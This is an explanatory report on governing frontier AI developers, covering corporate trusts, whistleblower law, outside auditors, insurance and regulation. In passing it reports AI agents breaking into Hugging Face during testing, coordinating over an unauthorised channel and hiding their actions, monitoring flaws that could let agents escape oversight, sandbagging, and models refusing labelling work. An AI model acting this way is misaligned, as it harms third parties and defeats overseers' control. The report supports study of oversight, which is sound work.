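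A power to delay launches would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. The power to require safeguards could cover such testing, because the 2025 conditions also put the development of models under the committee's review. But to act in this case, the committee would have had to hear about the May warnings. Its decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has required anything.

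The conditions could also change. One critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard for OpenAI to sell its shares at a reasonable price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would have to do so while a very large company argued that its future depended on their answer.

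### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve the problem by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of stock, Class T, which has no financial value but lets the trustees elect directors. At first they could elect only a few, but the number rose over time to a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trustees as five people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, insulated from any financial interest in the company.

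The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one appointment, and they serve one-year terms. This keeps investors out of the choice, but the trustees answer mainly to one another, and the company they oversee has some influence over who joins them. In October 2026 one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

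The trustees cannot themselves dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that they can elect and remove their own directors, who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. To replace Amodei against those directors' wishes, the trustees would have to remove enough of them, elect others and wait for the new board to vote. Anthropic's prospectus also denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

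An empty seat can cancel the trust's majority. In early October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four had been vacant since a director resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The company's charter normally gives the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, then, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

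### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could defy investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay first published on the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

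The charter contains no power to dissolve the trust. According to loops, it lets the trust's share become an ordinary share only if the trust agrees. The power to dissolve the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited which directors the trust could choose. Outsiders could not tell from the available documents who could remove the trust.

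Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. It described five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
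| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Once the company is listed, the co-founders' share will decide who fills the board seats that the trust does not control, along with most other shareholder votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board.

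This structure would protect Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases. Lichtenberg quoted Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. But the structure would also protect managers, because the founders manage the company. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from needing an independent nominating committee because the trust controls a majority of the board. The Standard reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Its safety and risk committee, by contrast, consisted of two directors from outside management, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

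Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they would have a formal way to do what most of OpenAI's staff did when they revolted to bring Altman back. For example, if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, the founders and employees could side with him and use their votes against the trust. This might rescue the company from a foolish board, but it would also weaken the trust in the kind of conflict Anthropic created it for.

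Even so, the trust has much more power than an advisory council, and Anthropic's managers cannot abolish it on their own. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The members had no power to give orders, and Google, which had appointed them, could dismiss them without anyone's permission.

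### What employees can do

Employees brought down Google's council and reversed the OpenAI board's decision, although no company charter gave them either power. A year before the council, Google's staff had helped end the company's work on Project Maven. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that companies respond to such pressure because they fear losing the talent they need to compete. Employees can use the same pressure for any cause that most of them support, including their own wealth.

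A single employee who knows about a danger has much less power than thousands who sign a petition, and the company can penalise them financially for speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were most of their wealth. The agreements also forbade employees to mention that the agreements existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Even if that is true, the threat may have kept people quiet.

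Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer may not punish or silence certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

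The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who finds a fault by chance. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside assessors.

Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a broader federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or report security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also bar companies from making employees sign these rights away.

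### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A week after the dismissals, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak freely about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and to preserve the ability to monitor how advanced models reason.

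Their accounts of the reasons differ in detail. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter described him as having removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

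OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced the statement, in which OpenAI also promised to go ahead with outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on terms that the three researchers said fell short of that promise.

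In September an article described a design in OpenAI's new model, Astra, that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarised a later Wall Street Journal report, the company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats. The three deny breaking any rules and say they were trying to encourage more open collaboration across the field.

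OpenAI's statement did not identify the information, the people who received it or the policy that the researchers had violated, so outsiders cannot tell a serious leak from ordinary work with an assessor. A company that suspects a leak may have reasons to say little, such as the employees' privacy or a continuing inquiry. Wiblin thought the original explanations looked like pretexts, because each researcher received a different one in meetings held at the same hour. The differing explanations count against OpenAI's handling of the dismissals. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less critical employees.

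Someone independent of management could read the evidence without publishing it. The Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice, but OpenAI mentioned only an internal investigation in its statement. SB 53 might help the researchers if their warnings inside the company concerned a catastrophic risk, because OpenAI could have to prove its reasons. It would help less if the dispute is about what they told METR, because METR is not among the recipients the law lists.

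### Staff warnings about security

OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets. In November 2026 Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, cited five people familiar with the matter who said employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

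One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Another was that employees often modified the isolated environments in which they tested models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that repository. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

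OpenAI said that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The sources were anonymous, and former employees may have grievances, but the Hacktron break-in supports their concern about the shared repository.

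Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 about the risk of Chinese spying. He shared it with some board members after a hacker had broken into the company's internal messages. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. There is too little public evidence to say who was right.

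Better security can weaken oversight by staff. If OpenAI lets employees see only their own projects, a spy can steal less, but a safety researcher may no longer notice a dangerous experiment in another team. The company could reduce this risk by giving its safety staff wider access than other employees and recording what they open.

### The five questions inside the company

| Question | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Staff |
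|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | At OpenAI, the Foundation. At Anthropic, the trust for most seats and mainly the founders for the rest | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Managers |
| Who pays it? | Usually the company | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | The company, partly in shares |
| What may it see? | All books and records, but mostly what managers present | Advance notice of certain major decisions | Their own work, and sometimes that of others |
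| What may it order? | Almost anything, including the chief executive's dismissal | Nothing directly, but it elects and removes directors | Nothing, but they can object, resign or report |
| Who can remove it? | Whoever appoints it | Before the listing, a supermajority of investors. Under the structure proposed for the listing, possibly the founders and employees together | Managers, within the limits of employment law |

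Directors have the power to act, but they depend on managers for information that employees already have. Employees depend on managers for their jobs, so a direct channel between employees and directors would help both. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director or officer accused in a report. A test can go wrong in days, and less than seven weeks passed between the first warnings at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly report might have reached the board too late.

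## Outside assessors, and who checks them

Outside assessors do not work for the developer's managers, so they can report what employees might be afraid to say. But they need the developer's permission to see anything that an ordinary customer can't. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Developers that share more usually do so through private contracts, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

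### From contract to consequence

An assessment begins with an agreement about its scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions they agreed with the company on 29 July. These covered which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. One question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how far the intrusion reached, and the quality of the company's own inquiry and repairs, so the investigators had no mandate to judge the company's conduct.

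They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Their report would have relied on that selection if they had stopped after two days. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the agents organised the attack. To check whether anything was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity.

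The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the research prototype that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more than this. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

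Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could tell readers if it had removed something important, and they noted one cut, about the prototype's training and use. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood stood by their findings but, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, said their drafting and redaction had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. An assessor that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism even if it isn't paid. METR took no payment for this work, but the investigators did their analysis with free computing credits from OpenAI, worth about $400,000.

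Other assessments have given the developer more control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said assessors needed its approval to publish results before a model's release. It also had the final say over its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR sent each company a private report, and each approved the non-public facts about itself that could appear in the public version.

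When outside assessors find a problem, the developer usually decides what happens next. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and they found flaws that could have let agents escape it. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. A contract could give assessors the right to test again after a repair and to publish the result. This would add little to the cost of the original work, and outsiders would no longer have to rely on the developer's own account of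 its repairs.

### Records too large to read

The July investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These review agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. Wijk and colleagues called them "often unreliable". The review agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reviewing.

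GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on agent records that people had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. Two of Anthropic's models refused to label any of the records.

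A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an assessor has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sandbagging. The AI tool would find 80 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about one flag in 63 would be correct. People would need about 850 hours to review the flags at ten minutes each, and would still miss 20 cases. Hall and Thompson concluded that such tools are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough to catch nearly every instance.

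### What a full audit would require

Brundage and his co-authors want assessments to become more like financial audits. In what they call "frontier AI auditing", outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditor would look at the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

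They proposed several rules to keep auditors independent:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms prevent a developer from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, observes a cooling-off period.
- Auditors choose their own measures and can change the scope when new issues emerge.
- Developers can correct factual errors but cannot exert undue influence on the conclusions.

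An auditor's level of access would depend on how much confidence the audit has to provide. Auditors could examine the inside of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and could interview staff. To protect secrets, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, since a developer can change a model within days of an audit.

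Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The first level is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI. The paper proposes the second level, at which auditors get more access and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so anyone reading an audit today must accept some risk that the developer hid something important.

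The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose as embedded assessors in November. They know the work well, but their employers would gain customers if audits became standard. However, the paper also recommends a body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, which would restrict those employers. According to the paper, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

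### Who pays the assessor

The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

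Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
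3. Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

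Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

The reforms match the conditions for preventing collusion. Random assignment meant that a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, back-checks made false reports more likely to be caught, and paying auditors for accuracy gave them a financial reason to report honestly. The researchers introduced the first three reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

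Differences between AI assessments and smoke measurements make the result harder to transfer. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the number with a legal limit, but few AI risks have an agreed limit. Random assignment also needs a large group of interchangeable auditors, but a biosecurity laboratory can't replace a group that studies how models reason. Central payment and back-checks would be easier to copy. For example, a fund that all developers pay into could hire a second assessor to repeat a random tenth of the first assessor's tests.

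The market for credit ratings is closer to this one, with few firms and difficult judgements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) examines the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to a similar level. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their top grade to many mortgage securities that later failed. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, but under the final law, the securities regulator had to study the idea first, and issuers still choose their agencies.

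Congress went further with company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. The following year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. Those companies still pay their own auditors, but a compulsory levy funds the board. The board has needed supervision itself. The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for doing so. The proposed overseer of AI auditors is modelled on this board, and it would need cooling-off rules for its own employees as well.

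### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company for a period with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman also promised to give assessors employee-like access at OpenAI.

The companies took a harder line in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. Assessors had set out their minimum conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions,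 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that the six work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, and that the company encourages its staff to share information with the six.

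OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These agreements are narrower and differ a good deal from one another.

| Assessor | Task and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with a team of six | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
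| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and mostly pre-approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
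| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

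Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage an employee who, for example, noticed the agents' unauthorised channel in May and wanted to tell someone outside.

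Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The assessors' tasks also leave gaps. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like a contractor's, and he cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is evidence of its independence, but an assessor that the developer might later buy has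 an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it.

One of Apollo's tasks is to assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. That requires finding rare events in a huge volume of records, and Hall and Thompson found that current AI tools do this poorly.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly call the agreements a first step. No law forced it to sign them, and the assessors it chose are capable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company as saying the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also said that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. There is some precedent, since the July investigation grew from two days to six. OpenAI also has real secrets to protect,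 and an assessor who works for several developers is an obvious target for spies.

However, Anthropic has similar secrets and mostly the same rivals, and it gave METR far more access a month earlier, so secrecy explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's agreements should produce useful findings, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic's other arrangements are also much weaker than its agreement with METR. It has three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest, including SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, need its approval to publish. Anthropic's first embedded assessor is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in assessment over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety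 concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic requires assessors to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Faculty may do careful work, but Anthropic should explain how a partnership of that size meets the requirement for financial independence.

### When an assessor causes the harm

Assessors can also do damage. To measure how well a model can hack, a tester gives it something to attack, often with some of the model's safeguards switched off. If the tester sets up the test environment badly, the model may attack real systems. In 2026, ITPro identified the security testing firm Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

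In 2025, OpenAI had named Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, among the independent laboratories that gave OpenAI's tests "an additional layer of validation". Irregular's independence did not prevent the errors, and because several developers relied on it, its mistakes could affect all of them.

Responsibility for containing the model can also be unclear. The developer may assume that the assessor has isolated the test environment, while the assessor may expect the developer to notice if a model escapes. Their contract should state who checks the environment before the test, who watches the model during it and who can stop it. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established best practices. Without that condition, people harmed by a careless test might have nobody to sue.

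Measures that protect a developer from its assessors can weaken the assessment. In the summer's monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the outside researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. An escort makes theft less likely, but also lets the company see which files the assessors open and which employees they talk to. METR has therefore asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. A developer could log access to files but not record the interviews, which would protect most of its technical secrets without exposing employees who want to speak.

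### Rules for the assessors

Until recently an organisation could call itself an AI auditor without meeting any legal standard. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate and suspend independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must report every year. A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it if the payment does not depend on the results.

The payment rule prevents a developer from paying an IVO for a favourable report, but the developer can still reward a lenient IVO by rehiring it. California could reduce this problem by requiring multi-year contracts that the developer cannot end early, or by making a developer explain publicly why it changed its IVO.

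Suspension is a real penalty, but the state may be reluctant to use it. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model, suspending one could leave a developer without an assessor for months. The state would then be under pressure to overlook poor work. Yearly reports could help it notice trouble earlier, especially if they include the number of serious findings and what the developers did about each.

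A second California measure, AB 1405, provides for a public registry of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 text also let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A registry makes it easier to find out who is doing this work, but being listed doesn't prove that an auditor is competent. Connecticut is starting with a pilot programme. If someone other than the participants evaluates the results, the state should be able to find faults in the arrangement before developers and assessors depend on it.

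### Private regulators, insurers and the risk of capture

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private assessors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

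This could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire, and let methods change faster than legislation. The government's task would also be easier in principle, because it would only need to measure results, such as the number of crashes for self-driving cars. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, so a clean record proves little. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. Over five years, the strict regulator would have about a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lax one about 90%. The government would probably see no difference between them until a catastrophe happened. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, repeated tests and planted flaws.

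Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator, as issuers of securities could choose the most lenient rating agency. Hadfield and Clark recognised that private regulators could serve the industry instead of the public, and relied on the government to supervise them. Their proposal therefore still needs a competent and independent government agency. It would probably be smaller than one that did all the testing, but it would need nearly as much expertise.

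The Institute for Law and AI has proposed compulsory insurance instead. An insurer that covers a developer's liability would have to pay for accidents the developer causes, so it has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices. For the same reason, it has less to gain from a lenient inspection than an auditor does.

But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, its policy pays at most $1 billion, and a $20 million test would halve the risk. On average, the test would save society $50 million but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. The policy would have to cover at least $4 billion for the insurer to recoup the cost. Insurers also have little past data for setting prices, and they can't cover a disaster that would bankrupt them. Compulsory insurance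 looks better suited to ordinary and moderately large accidents than to the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most.

Brundage and colleagues suggested a more limited use of insurance. Governments would decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from existing policies, and would require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit cover for those risks. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for audits, but would not be expected to replace a regulator.

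In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that AI auditing could itself be captured. This is likely because only a few companies build frontier models, so an assessor that loses one as a client may lose a large share of its income. Expensive requirements could also protect established assessors and developers from newcomers.

Licensing can make this worse if established assessors help to write the conditions for a licence. New assessors could enter more easily if the conditions were few and based on skill. Funding assessors through a compulsory levy would make them less dependent on any one developer, and back-checks would show which of them miss things. Someone has to collect the levy, order the back-checks and withdraw licences, and only a government can make developers and assessors comply.

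## Government regulation of AI developers

Levies, back-checks and licences for assessors all depend on government authority. People disagree about whether governments should also regulate the developers themselves, and about which powers a regulator would need.

### The case for official oversight

An AI company weighs its own gains and losses, but an accident with one of its models can harm people who never bought anything from it. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A regulator can act before the harm happens. Courts can make a company compensate its victims afterwards, but the company can't pay more than it owns, and compensation is little use to victims who have died.

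Developers also know things that nobody else can find out without their help. OpenAI never sold the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, so no customer could have tested it. Outside assessors need the developer's permission to examine such models, but a regulator can have a legal right to do so.

Finally, companies can withdraw their promises. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei himself argued in his essay of 30 November that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines.

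Anthropic and OpenAI both support some kind of federal law, but others want much more regulation. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

### The case against

Laws take years to write, and the technology may change before they are finished. The European Union first designed its AI Act for systems with a specific purpose, and added a section on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. The late addition left gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to report any "serious incident" but defines this term only for AI systems, which it treats separately from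 models.

The usual reply is to let an agency fill in the details and update them. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as needed. But this gives officials more discretion, which worries people who distrust them.

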